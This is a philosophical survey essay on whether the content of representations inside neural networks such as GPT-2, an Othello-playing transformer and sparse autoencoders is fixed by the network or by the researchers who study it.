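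Harding's conditions are more useful for rejecting contents than for choosing one, because positive sentiment, approval of the film and flattering words occur together in most reviews. The researcher must also specify the task, because the same state may help GPT-2 both classify reviews and continue them.

### Relations inside the network

The content of a network's states may not depend on anything outside the network. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, argues that the relations among a network's parts can fix what they represent. He starts from consciousness. If conscious experience depends only on the brain, the brain state of someone who sees a red square can't equally well encode a green triangle, whereas different decoders can turn the same string of bits into a picture or into music. Lässig measures ambiguity as the conditional entropy $H(I \mid R)$,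 the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation $I$ when the representation $R$ is known.

He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 units and ten output units, one for each digit. Then he shuffled the output units and tried to work out from the weights alone which digit each unit stood for. For every pair of units, he computed the cosine similarity of their incoming weights, which gave a ten-by-ten table $G$ for each network. He averaged the tables of five networks whose order he knew. For each of ten test networks, he searched all 3,628,800 possible orders for the one that came closest to this average:

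$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \lVert G_{\mathrm{ref}} - P_\sigma G_{\mathrm{test}} P_\sigma^{\top} \rVert_F$$

Here $P_\sigma$ puts the units in the order $\sigma$, and the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between the tables. He also trained a transformer on the tables of 800 networks and tested it on 200 others.

| How the network was trained | Units identified by matching tables | Units identified by the transformer |
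|---|---|---|
| with dropout (training switches off a random 20% of hidden units at each step) | 100% | about 75% |
| without dropout | 38% | about 25% |
| not at all | 12% | about 10% |

Guessing gives 10%. Networks with and without dropout were about equally good at recognising digits, so a network's success at its task doesn't show how ambiguous its weights are. Matching also worked well between networks with hidden layers of different sizes. In another test, a decoder estimated how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates explained 84% of the variance for networks without dropout and 70% for networks with it.

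One might object that Lässig's method is itself an external decoder. He answers that a picture format is an arbitrary convention, whereas his decoders find a pattern that recurs in separately trained networks. He is right about the pattern, but the names of the digits come from the five reference networks, whose outputs already had labels. The match shows that a unit has the same place among its neighbours as the units labelled "3" in those networks. Without the labels, the table would still show which units are alike, but not that they have anything to do with digits.

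Lässig acknowledges that he measured $H(I \mid R, C)$, where the context $C$ includes the dataset and the kind of thing to be decoded. He considers this a practical limitation, partly because a classifier could tell from a network's weights whether it had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for networks trained with dropout. However, the classifier only had to distinguish two datasets, and it had been trained on labelled examples of both. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more general reason for doubt. Indefinitely many systems of representations could be internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them to our world.

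In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory suggests another condition, that relations between vehicles represent relations between things only if some operation in the network uses them. Nothing in a digit classifier compares one output unit's weights with another's, so Lässig can use the similarities in his table but the network does not. Transformers are better candidates because their attention heads compare activation vectors directly.

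A similar test for GPT-2's sentiment direction would measure the angles between it and many other directions, then compare them with the corresponding angles in Pythia. At best, this would show that the two models have matching directions. Lässig's method also did no better than chance when he used only two output units, because swapping two units leaves their similarity unchanged. The same problem could arise for a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, since it may have exactly two output units.

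### Egan's charge against Shea

Egan argues that Shea arrives at a single content only by relying on theorists' preferences. She accepts that his correlations are objective, but she thinks there are too many of them. The frog's cells fire in response to flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects, and in her view the frog exploits all three correlations equally. Shea chooses the last because it makes the explanation simpler and more transparent. Egan thinks a theory of content without an interpreter can't appeal to what theorists find transparent.

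Shea replies that explanations describe objective relations of dependence, as other sciences assume. Egan answers that this doesn't help Shea choose among the three explanations, because all of them describe such relations.

A stronger reply is to ask what the selection depended on. If small dark things had never been nutritious, evolution wouldn't have favoured catching them, because frogs would have gained nothing by it. If the nutritious things had been large and pale, a response to large pale things would have served the frogs just as well. Similarly, if people's opinions of films had no effect on what they wrote, a state that tracked their opinions would not have helped GPT-2, while a state that tracked upcoming praise still would have. This asymmetry doesn't depend on which explanation anyone prefers.

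But this reply depends on how the task is described. Egan points out that the frog's state comes out as representing nutritious objects only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. If the task were to catch flies, the correlation with flies would be the direct one. Catching a fly leads to nutrition, then survival, then offspring, and evolution doesn't make any one of these outcomes the obvious choice for the task. GPT-2 is an easier case than the frog because its engineers wrote down its loss as a formula, and training responded only to the value of that formula. But the formula covers only text. A theorist who wants the state to represent opinions about films has to choose a more distant outcome as the task, and Egan can then fairly ask who made that choice.

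Philosophers who rely on selection also disagree about whether a state's content depends on what it responds to or on what it leads to. Egan describes Karen Neander's view that a toad's prey-catching cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus because this is what they respond to. GPT-2's state would then represent the flattering words already on the page, whereas on Shea's view it would represent the ones to come. Egan concludes that such ascriptions are only a gloss. The disagreement could also mean that one theory is wrong, but no fact about GPT-2's training would show which.

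### One state with several contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue from the practice of neuroscientists, who often treat one brain state as representing several things. Their main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which two monkeys watched a field of moving red and green dots. At the start of each trial, a cue indicated whether the monkey should judge the direction of movement or the colour. Most of the recorded prefrontal neurons responded to a mixture of movement, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice, but the activity of the whole population was much easier to interpret. It varied with the movement along one axis and with the colour along another, roughly at right angles to the first, in the same trials. Hacohen and Vishne take this to be a single neural state with two contents.

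Hacohen and Vishne think this is a problem for original content because representation is exclusive. A state that represents red is wrong whenever it occurs without anything red, so it can't also represent leftward movement, which would make it right on some of those occasions. It could represent "red or moving left", but that is a third content with its own conditions for being right. They compare this to marriage. In a monogamous world, someone can have two spouses only if each marriage holds under a different country's law. Likewise, a state can have two contents only relative to two different things.

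A defender of original content can say that the two things are different natural functions, each with its own history of selection. Hacohen and Vishne reply that nature provides both functions together, and that a researcher can separate them only by attending to one and ignoring the other. Each content therefore depends partly on her focus.

A state that has different contents relative to different functions doesn't seem to need an interpreter to have them. A woman can be the eldest in her family and the youngest in her office at the same time, and a speaker's interests determine only which of these relations gets mentioned. Likewise, a state could represent movement relative to one function and colour relative to another without anyone attending to either.

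It is also doubtful that the monkeys' brains had only one vehicle. In Hacohen and Vishne's own schematic example, two neurons fire at rates

$$n_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}Y, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y$$

so that the sum of the rates gives $X$ and the difference gives $Y$. Hacohen and Vishne count the pair of neurons as the vehicle, since neither neuron is enough by itself. But the sum can change while the difference stays the same, which is a good reason to count them as two vehicles. In GPT-2, a researcher can patch the component along the sentiment direction and leave the activations at right angles to it as they were. If another direction there tracks whether the review is in the past tense, each direction can have a content of its own.

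The argument is harder to answer when two later parts of a network read the same direction for different purposes. The direction's content would then be relative to the part that reads it, and a claim about that content would be incomplete if it didn't specify the part. Hacohen and Vishne go further and conclude that no neural representation in neuroscience has original content, even if it has only one content, because neuroscientists should have a single notion of representation. That reason is a preference about how to build a theory, and a defender of original content need not share it. Hacohen and Vishne also say they are not denying that thoughts have original content.

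### Preferring the less accurate model

Geiger and colleagues find a role for the observer in Harding's third condition. In the earlier task of comparing two pairs, a network might follow the circuit of three equality gates on every input except one. On that input, two different faces produce the state that matching faces otherwise produce, and the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the state misrepresented the faces as the same.

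But another circuit has a middle variable that behaves just like the network's state, including on the odd input. If a causal abstraction must match the network exactly, the network implements this circuit. Here the variable stands for something like "the faces match, or they are these two", so the state is correct. To call the state mistaken, a researcher has to prefer the simpler circuit even though it is a less accurate model of the network. The sentiment direction raises the same problem. If it responds strongly to "Great, another sequel", the state may misrepresent a sarcastic review as praise, or it may correctly represent "praise, or sarcasm that sounds like praise".

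Geiger and colleagues suggest two ways to justify the preference. The first is that simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions. This gives researchers a reason to use them, but it makes the error depend on what researchers want. The second, more promising, is that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. The simple circuit would then be an ideal that the system moves towards, regardless of who describes it.

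Training is a correcting system of this kind. For every training text, one can ask how the loss would change if the activation $h$ moved slightly along the sentiment direction:

$$g = \left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\ell\!\left(h + \epsilon\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right)\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

Training computes slopes like this one to adjust the weights. If $g$ is positive for the sarcastic review, GPT-2 would have predicted the following words better with a lower projection. In a sense, then, the projection was too high, and no interpreter has to decide that it was.

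However, the slope is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every activation would be a little wrong. Every other direction also has a slope, including random ones. The slope therefore shows that a different activation would have improved prediction, but not that the activation was wrong about *sentiment*. Once training stops, nothing corrects GPT-2's errors unless someone trains it again. A defender has to say that past corrections still set the standard for the finished network, much as evolutionary history makes pumping blood the heart's job.

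### How far the training history reaches

Training history can rule out many contents. Suppose the sentiment direction correlated slightly with the day of the week on which people wrote their reviews, but this correlation never helped prediction. Then training didn't select the direction for that correlation, and a researcher who says the direction represents weekdays is wrong on any account that relies on selection, even if her probe works.

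The training history can't determine which of two properties a state represents if the two always occurred together in the training data. If reviewers had praised films exactly when they approved of them, training would have equally rewarded a state that tracked approval and one that tracked praise. Sarcasm and faint praise separate the two in a large collection of web text, but there may be finer distinctions that no text in the collection tests.

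Appealing to training history also leaves the vehicle of the content somewhat vague. Training adjusts all the weights together, and nothing in the process marks one direction as the unit that has the content. Tigges and colleagues' five methods gave somewhat different directions, and the history of the weights doesn't obviously give a reason to choose one over the others. Mallory would add that the weights may have contents separate from those of the activations.

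Even when the history fixes a content, English may have no word for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a language model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because the pressures that shaped the model were so different from those that shaped us. The sentiment direction may track some mixture of approval, formality and genre that is useful only for predicting web text. "Sentiment" would then be the closest available label, and how well it fit would depend on which differences the researchers care about.

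Researchers have one advantage over biologists, who can't rerun the evolution of the frog. They can retrain a small network on reviews that more often contain approval without praise or praise without approval, and see whether a similar direction emerges and which of the two it correlates with. This would be fairly direct evidence about what the selection depended on. But the new network would have different weights, and someone would have to decide which of its directions corresponds to the old one.

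## If content comes from the observer, can it explain anything?

Retraining might show whether a direction tracks approval or praise, but the label "sentiment" could still owe something to the people who chose it. Suppose it owes everything to them, so that the sentiment direction in GPT-2 has only interpretive content. GPT-2 was predicting text before anyone supplied that content, which suggests the following argument:

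1. GPT-2 would turn the same text into the same output if nobody had ever studied it.
2. If nobody had ever studied it, its sentiment direction would have no interpretive content.
3. So the output doesn't depend on that content.
4. A fact explains an output only if the output depends on it.
5. So the interpretive content of the direction doesn't explain the output.

Step 1 is about the people who study the network, not its designers. The designers decided which number stands for the token "movie". If they had let that number stand for "banana", training would have produced different weights. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the content of the input and output states, because that content was assigned before training and helped to shape the network.

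Researchers can also interfere later. An engineer who thinks a direction stands for deception might subtract it from the activations, and the output would then depend partly on her belief. But the network would respond the same way if she had subtracted the direction by accident.

Step 4 is easier to dispute, and its plausibility depends on what we want to explain.

### An output, a function and a success

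Step 4 seems right when we want to know why GPT-2 gave "great" a high score after a particular review. The philosopher James Woodward holds that causal information explains because it tells us what would have happened if things had been different. For a single run, the text, the weights and the activations determine what would have happened. Lowering the projection onto the sentiment direction may lower the score for "great", but renaming the direction has no effect on it.

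Content may explain nothing even if the vehicle that carries it is real. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, agrees with Shea that physical states or processes in the brain carry content, though he thinks these vehicles can be patterns across a whole population of cells. He says that tying content to vehicles fits it into causal explanations, but also raises the worry that content adds nothing to them, because the vehicle has the same effects whatever it stands for.

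This worry also applies to some original content. A network whose weights matched GPT-2's by chance would produce the same outputs, although its states would represent nothing on accounts that base content on history. But if training preserved the sentiment direction because it tracked praise, content based on that history helps explain why GPT-2 has the direction. A label applied in 2023 cannot explain anything about GPT-2's training, which had already finished.

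Step 4 is wrong when the question is why a process counts as computing one function rather than another. The rules of football explain why a kick was a goal, even though the ball's flight after the kick doesn't depend on them. Similarly, an engineer's decision to treat medium voltage as 0 explains why Shagrir's pair of gates counts as an adder for her purposes, although the voltages would have been the same without her.

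Success is harder to account for. GPT-2 is good at predicting text, and people's eyes are good at staying on a target while their heads turn. We call a process successful by comparing it with a task, but a complete list of activations doesn't include the task. Content might connect the two.

### Mathematics in the theory, edges in the gloss

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) argues that the link doesn't require everyday content. She is a realist about vehicles and their causal powers, but she has doubts about their content, which she divides into mathematical and cognitive content.

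A mechanism's states have mathematical content when a theory says which function the mechanism computes. The inputs then stand for the function's arguments and the outputs for its values. For example, the vision scientist David Marr described an early stage of vision as a filter. It blurs the array of light intensities on the retina and then takes a second derivative, which helps later stages find sharp changes in brightness. Another of her examples is a theory of how people reach for objects. At one stage, the brain subtracts the position of the hand, $X_{ee}$, from the position of the target, $X_t$:

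$$X_{dv} = X_t - X_{ee}$$

The result is the displacement the hand has to make. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port could use the same subtraction to set his course. This kind of description doesn't depend on the surroundings, so Marr's filter would still compute the same function if it were part of an auditory system.

Cognitive content is content in the ordinary sense, as when we say that a state represents an edge or the position of a hand. Egan puts it in the gloss. Marr wanted to know how animals see what is where, and talk of edges shows his readers how the mathematics answers that question. Theorists choose what to say a state represents partly for convenience. For example, Marr's "edge" state responds to changes in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. If that list is too mixed to be useful, a theorist can say instead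 that the state represents a discontinuity in the image.

To show that a change in cognitive content needn't change the computation, she imagines a visual mechanism that tracks edges on Earth and an exact duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently. The duplicate tracks shadows, which is just as useful there, but in her view the two mechanisms are computationally the same. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find that textbook harder to use than one about edges.

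She explains success with facts about the environment, which she includes in the theory. For instance, a physical boundary usually lies where sharp brightness changes coincide at several scales. She thinks these facts and the mathematics are, strictly speaking, enough to explain how the filter helps the animal see. In a room with distorted lighting, the filter computes its usual function but no longer helps, and we say that it misrepresents the room.

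The same division would work for GPT-2, with "sentiment" as the gloss. The theory would describe the projection onto the sentiment direction and the weights that act on it, and would include the fact that people who have praised a film usually keep praising it.

Some of Egan's opponents, including Jerry Fodor, hold that content is both essential and naturalistic. Content is essential if a theory would count a state with different content as a different kind of state. It is naturalistic if it is determined by a relation, such as a causal one, that we can describe without mentioning meaning or intention. In 2014, Egan listed these as commitments of the view she rejects. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, quotes her later papers and reconstructs the two conditions as a requirement. On this reading, content explains something only if it is part of the theory, and it is part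 of the theory only if it is both essential and naturalistic.

Interpretive content fails the second condition by definition, since it depends on what somebody intends or takes a state to mean. But Egan's own mathematical content seems to fail it too. She thinks it unlikely that any naturalistic relation connects brain states to numbers, and she says theorists have a pragmatic reason for assigning this content, since they already understand the functions involved. Applying the condition to all content would remove the mathematics from her theory. If the condition applies only to cognitive content, then her theory already includes content that theorists assign for their own purposes, which they use to specify the function the mechanism computes.

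### The circuit that keeps the eyes still

Shagrir agrees with much of this, including that the core of a computational theory is mathematical. But he thinks that a mathematical description with a gloss doesn't explain why computing this particular function leads to representations of edges and not, say, of colours. To explain that, he appeals to mirroring, and his main example is a circuit that controls eye movements.

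If you turn your head while reading a sign, your eyes turn the other way at the same speed and the image stays still. Canals behind the ears register the movement of the head. The eye muscles need a signal for position as well as one for velocity, and a group of cells in the brainstem produces the position signal from the velocity signal. Neuroscientists call these cells the neural integrator. Let $e$ be the horizontal angle of the eye, $\dot e$ its velocity, $u$ the circuit's input and $r$ its output. Then

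$$e(t) = e(0) + \int_0^t \dot e(s)\,ds, \qquad r(t) = r(0) + \int_0^t u(s)\,ds$$

The first equation is about the eye and the second is about the cells. Suppose one unit of input stands for one degree per second and one unit of output for one degree. If the eyes have to turn at 20 degrees per second for half a second, an input of 20 for that time raises the output by 10, matching the 10 degrees the eyes have to turn. When the input returns to zero, the integral stops changing, so the output stays where it is. People can hold their gaze like this for dozens of seconds, even in complete darkness. If damage disrupts this memory, the eyes drift to a resting position.

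The two equations have the same form, and this is the match that Shagrir calls mirroring. In general, a system that computes a function $g$ mirrors a relation $R$ in some other domain if there is a mapping $I$ such that

$$g(x) = y \iff \langle I(x), I(y)\rangle \in R$$

For the eye, $I$ maps the input to a velocity and the output to a position, and $R$ is the relation between the two. Shagrir also requires that the input and output represent what $I$ maps them to.

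A wiring diagram can show how the cells integrate, but not why integration is the right operation. Shagrir says the match explains this because we can use it to work out what would happen if things were different. If the circuit computed an exponential, or if position depended on velocity in some other way, the output would no longer be a signal for eye position.

Representation matters in this account because many pairs of quantities are related by integration. The volume of water in a bathtub, for example, is the integral of the flow from the tap (if the plug is in), so the circuit mirrors the bathtub as well as the eye. But the match with the bathtub does not explain why the image of the sign stays still. On Shagrir's account, the match with the eye explains the circuit's success because the cells' signals stand for velocity and position rather than flow and volume.

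He also sets this out as a derivation. Its premises are that the input stands for a velocity, that the circuit turns this input into a certain output, that $R$ relates the velocity to whatever the output stands for, and that $R$ is the relation between velocity and position. It follows that the output stands for a position. The derivation is valid, but under its third premise the output already stands for whatever $R$ pairs with that velocity, which is very close to the conclusion.

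### Would correlation be enough?

A critic can explain the steady gaze without saying that the signals stand for anything. Let $\dot e$ be the velocity that would cancel the turn of the head. Suppose that the input is proportional to it, so that $u = k\dot e$, and that the output starts at the right value, $r(0) = k\,e(0)$. Then

$$r(t) = k\,e(0) + k\int_0^t \dot e(s)\,ds = k\,e(t)$$

The output is always proportional to the position the eyes need to reach. If the muscles turn the eyes by one degree for every $k$ units of output, the image stays still. The bathtub is irrelevant because no nerve connects it to the circuit. Egan would include such facts in the theory, as she does with the link between sharp brightness changes and physical boundaries. Shagrir counts mirroring as an objective condition that doesn't involve meaning. On his account, only the requirement that the signals represent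 something may depend on people.

He could reply that the thing to be explained already involves content, since some neuroscientists ask how the brain gets from representations of velocity to representations of position. But we can also ask why the image stays still, and the critic's explanation fully answers that question.

Errors don't clearly show that content explains anything either. In the dark, people's eyes slowly drift, usually by less than one degree per second, because the stored eye position changes. The same physical process makes the output wrong if it stands for where the eyes should be, but the output may still be right if it stands for where they are, because the eyes have drifted along with it.

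If representing a position just means being connected with it in this way and helping the eyes reach it, then the critic's explanation does include content, under another name. But that content would not depend on an interpreter, because people would hold their gaze just as well if neuroscientists all decided that the output stood for the volume of water in a bathtub.

### When the interpreter operates the machine

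Marr's example of a cash register, which Shagrir also discusses, is different. Marr asked why the machine adds prices instead of multiplying them, and he answered by citing the rules of the shop. Customers owe nothing if they buy nothing, and the order in which they present their goods doesn't change the bill. They also pay the same total if they split the goods into two piles and pay for each separately, and they get their money back if they return everything. Addition satisfies these rules, so a machine that adds will produce the right bills.

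Explaining why the bills are right also requires the digits to stand for prices, which they do only because people use them that way. The keys the cashier presses correlate with the prices on the labels, as a critic can again point out, but they do so because she reads the keys as prices. If she took them for shelf numbers, the machine would add just as well, but the bills would be wrong.

| What changes | Gaze | Bills |
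|---|---|---|
| the device computes a different function | slips | wrong |
| the outside relation changes | slips | wrong |
| researchers describe the signals differently | steady | right |
| the people operating the device read its signals differently | (nobody operates it) | wrong |

So interpretive content can help explain success if the interpreters are part of the process that succeeds. The cashier's own thoughts do explain the success, but the digits have their content because people like her use them as prices, so citing the content is a short way of citing that use.

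GPT-2's hidden states are more like the integrator, as long as researchers only study them. Once an engineer builds a tool that reads the sentiment direction and sends angry messages to a complaints department, the direction's interpretive content helps explain why the right messages arrive there. That content still doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicts text well.

### Face cells that compute the same function

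Heemskerk accepts the demand that content be both essential and naturalistic, and argues that it sometimes is. The main example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in the macaque brain that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used principal components analysis to find the combinations of measurements that varied most. This gave them 25 numbers for a face's shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They modelled a cell's response by the dot product

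$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i x_i$$

where $x$ lists a face's 50 numbers and $a$ is the cell's preferred direction. For some cells the large entries of $a$ belong to shape, and for others they belong to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, so only content can explain why Chang and Tsao treat them as two kinds.

But cells with different values of $a$ compute different functions of $x$, just as doubling and tripling are different functions even though both are multiplications. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the entries of $a$, which come from the cell's responses to features of real faces. This reply describes how the researchers found the numbers. Egan could accept it, use the numbers to distinguish the cells, and count it among the facts about the environment that the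 first shape number varies with the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. So this case doesn't seem to show that content is essential.

The argument that content can be naturalistic is stronger. Heemskerk limits a state's content to what earlier cells can detect and later cells can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times per second for green and 100 times for blue, but every later cell responds to any rate above 50 as it does to 50. An experimenter could use recordings of the neuron to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain could not, so the difference is not part of what the neuron represents for the animal.

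The same limit is useful for artificial networks, because a probe can recover a property that later layers ignore. The evidence about the monkeys is incomplete. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells, but they only hypothesised that the brain decodes the cells in a similar way, and Heemskerk says the hypothesis needs further tests.

To show that a change in content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat, like those of mannequins, and each begins to emit its own sound. The cells somehow come to respond to the sounds, and later cells can decode them. Either the monkeys can no longer recognise faces, or they recognise them by different processing. But the faces and the cells' inputs have changed along with the content, so a critic can attribute the difference to those changes instead.

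Interpretive content couldn't pass even this test. If Chang and Tsao had called the shape numbers "sound", the monkeys would still have recognised faces. This isn't a problem for Heemskerk, who sets out to defend the claim that content doesn't simply derive from our interpretations. But that defence, if it works, supports only content that needs no observer.

### Using the environment as a model

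In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond gives the observer a larger role. He asks what scientists gain by describing the brain in representational terms, rather than what property representation is. He answers that these descriptions let scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another.

Suppose you find a computer on a beach and want to know how it works. If you think of its voltages as 1s and 0s, you can use logic as a model of its wiring and predict what should come out when you put in two 1s. Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. They use an irregularity in the moon's motion to understand one of the device's parts, a pin that moves in a slot.

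On this account, neuroscientists who say that a mouse's brain represents the way home are also borrowing a structure. The distances and directions the mouse has travelled determine the most efficient route back. If the mouse reliably takes that route, this relation is a good model of its behaviour, and a step-by-step method for calculating the route is a candidate model of what happens in its brain.

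Richmond treats misrepresentation as a departure from such a model. When someone sees a face in an electrical socket, the brain's response doesn't match the relation between visual features and actual faces. A scientist can set the case aside, much as a mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect, or study it to learn how the brain processes faces.

The same approach could guide research on GPT-2. In English, "not" often turns praise into criticism. A researcher who thinks of a direction as representing sentiment will therefore expect the projection onto it to fall when "not" appears before "incredible". If it does, she can look for the part of the network that causes the drop. Her label suggested the hypothesis, but whether it is right depends on how the network responds.

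Richmond calls this account realist because the models make claims about the brain's causal structure that can be true or false. He doesn't think the account requires a special property of representation. He says an ecologist can truthfully explain a change in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even though biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree". He concludes that scientists should describe a brain area as representing whatever domain gives the best models of it, given the questions they are asking.

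This supports ascribing content from a researcher's point of view, but not the claim that a state's interpretive content produces or explains its effects. The causal structure produces and explains them, and the ascription helps people find and understand that structure. Richmond can call the ascription explanatory because he uses "explanation" broadly, for the various scientific activities that advance our understanding of the brain. In the narrower sense used in step 4, the ascription would only be an aid to explanation. It is still more than a gloss on a finished theory, because it can give researchers ideas about what to include in the theory.

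### Which explanations can include it?

If "sentiment" is only interpretive content, it can't explain why GPT-2 produced a certain word, why training gave it this direction, or why it predicts text well. It can help explain why a hidden state counts as part of one computation and not another, but only relative to a chosen purpose or convention. It can also help explain why a larger system succeeds when people in it act on their reading of the state, as with the complaints tool. And it can help researchers understand the network if the label leads them to predictions that measuring the activations could show to be false.

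## How much do the features found in real networks depend on who is looking?

Researchers who expect a direction to stand for sentiment run different tests from researchers who expect it to stand for praise, so their findings might differ too. One way to see how much this matters is to keep a trained network fixed, vary the researchers' choices, and compare the results. A different choice might lead to a different vehicle or a different label for the same vehicle, or it might only make the same thing easier or harder to find.

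### Black and white, or mine and yours

A well-known case involves the board game Othello, in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour, so a disc can change colour many times in one game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer, 512-dimensional transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where players can place a disc. The researchers did not give the network the rules or show it a board. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top suggestion was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

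To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong in every layer, which wasn't much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. These more flexible probes still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so they probably weren't just computing the board state themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

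Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the other player ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. With these categories, a linear probe was enough to classify the discs.

| Probe | Categories | Best accuracy in any layer |
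|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The vocabulary mattered because black discs are "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's turns. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $s$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

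$$c = m\,s$$

Suppose the activations hold $m$ along one direction and $s$ along another. A linear probe can add the two with any weights, but it can't multiply them, and no weighted sum matches the sign of $ms$ for all four combinations of their signs. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time. The linear black-and-white probe achieved that accuracy.

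Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They edited the activations to change one square, then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the changed board. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" reduced this to 0.10. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the non-linear probe classifies the square as the new colour, reduced it to 0.12. Both groups could therefore control the same behaviour, although they described the board differently.

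Describing the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour mainly made the board easier to find and edit in the network. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours from "mine" and "yours", and vice versa. But the choice also reflects how this network was trained, since training could have produced a direction for black and this network seems not to have one. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of its attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes. The researchers did choose the words "mine" and "yours", however. The network predicts both players' moves, so "current player" and "other player" would describe the same directions equally well.

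Nanda and colleagues' second example is a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. They say that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". That seems right about linearity, since whether a representation is linear always depends on the property someone has in mind. But researchers could still find out which of the two quantities later layers use.

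Later work supports the second description of the Othello network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and a linear probe works even on a version with a single layer. But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. It may be using a shortcut, since most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves.

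### The same activations with another random seed

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no list of categories, which might make its results depend less on the researcher. They may still depend on the seed, a number that determines the autoencoder's random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 learned directions. Both processed the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the directions in one with those in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once using the weights that detect each direction and once using the weights that write it back. They counted a direction as shared if it had the same partner both times, with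 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their directions. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each shared only 30%.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a match this close is very unlikely to be chance. The threshold is still loose, and a stricter one would reduce the overlap.

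Some of the unshared directions were easy to label. One run had a direction for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The direction matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the directions in a typical run appeared in none of the others. They conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not list the features the model truly uses.

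In this experiment, the vehicle changes with the random seed. The researcher chooses the seed, but not out of interest in a particular subject such as Supreme Court citations. Training can produce any of several good sets of directions, and which one it produces is a matter of chance. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder may not notice that other sets were possible.

### Stable directions and shared planes

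Two runs can't show whether a direction is usually missing or was only missing once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions. For every direction $e_i$ in one run, they measured how often something similar appeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}$$

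The term after the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. About 52% of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable directions until it levelled off at around 8%.

Unstable directions also contributed less to the autoencoder's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable directions from the autoencoder's output and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable directions are active less often. Removing the stable directions still did far more damage to both. Many unstable directions responded to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics.

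Single unstable directions rarely reappeared from one run to the next, but together they covered nearly the same part of the space in every run, so they weren't random either. Similarly, two surveyors could lay square grids over the same field, one running north to south and the other diagonally. The grids would have no lines in common, but every point in the field would have a position on both.

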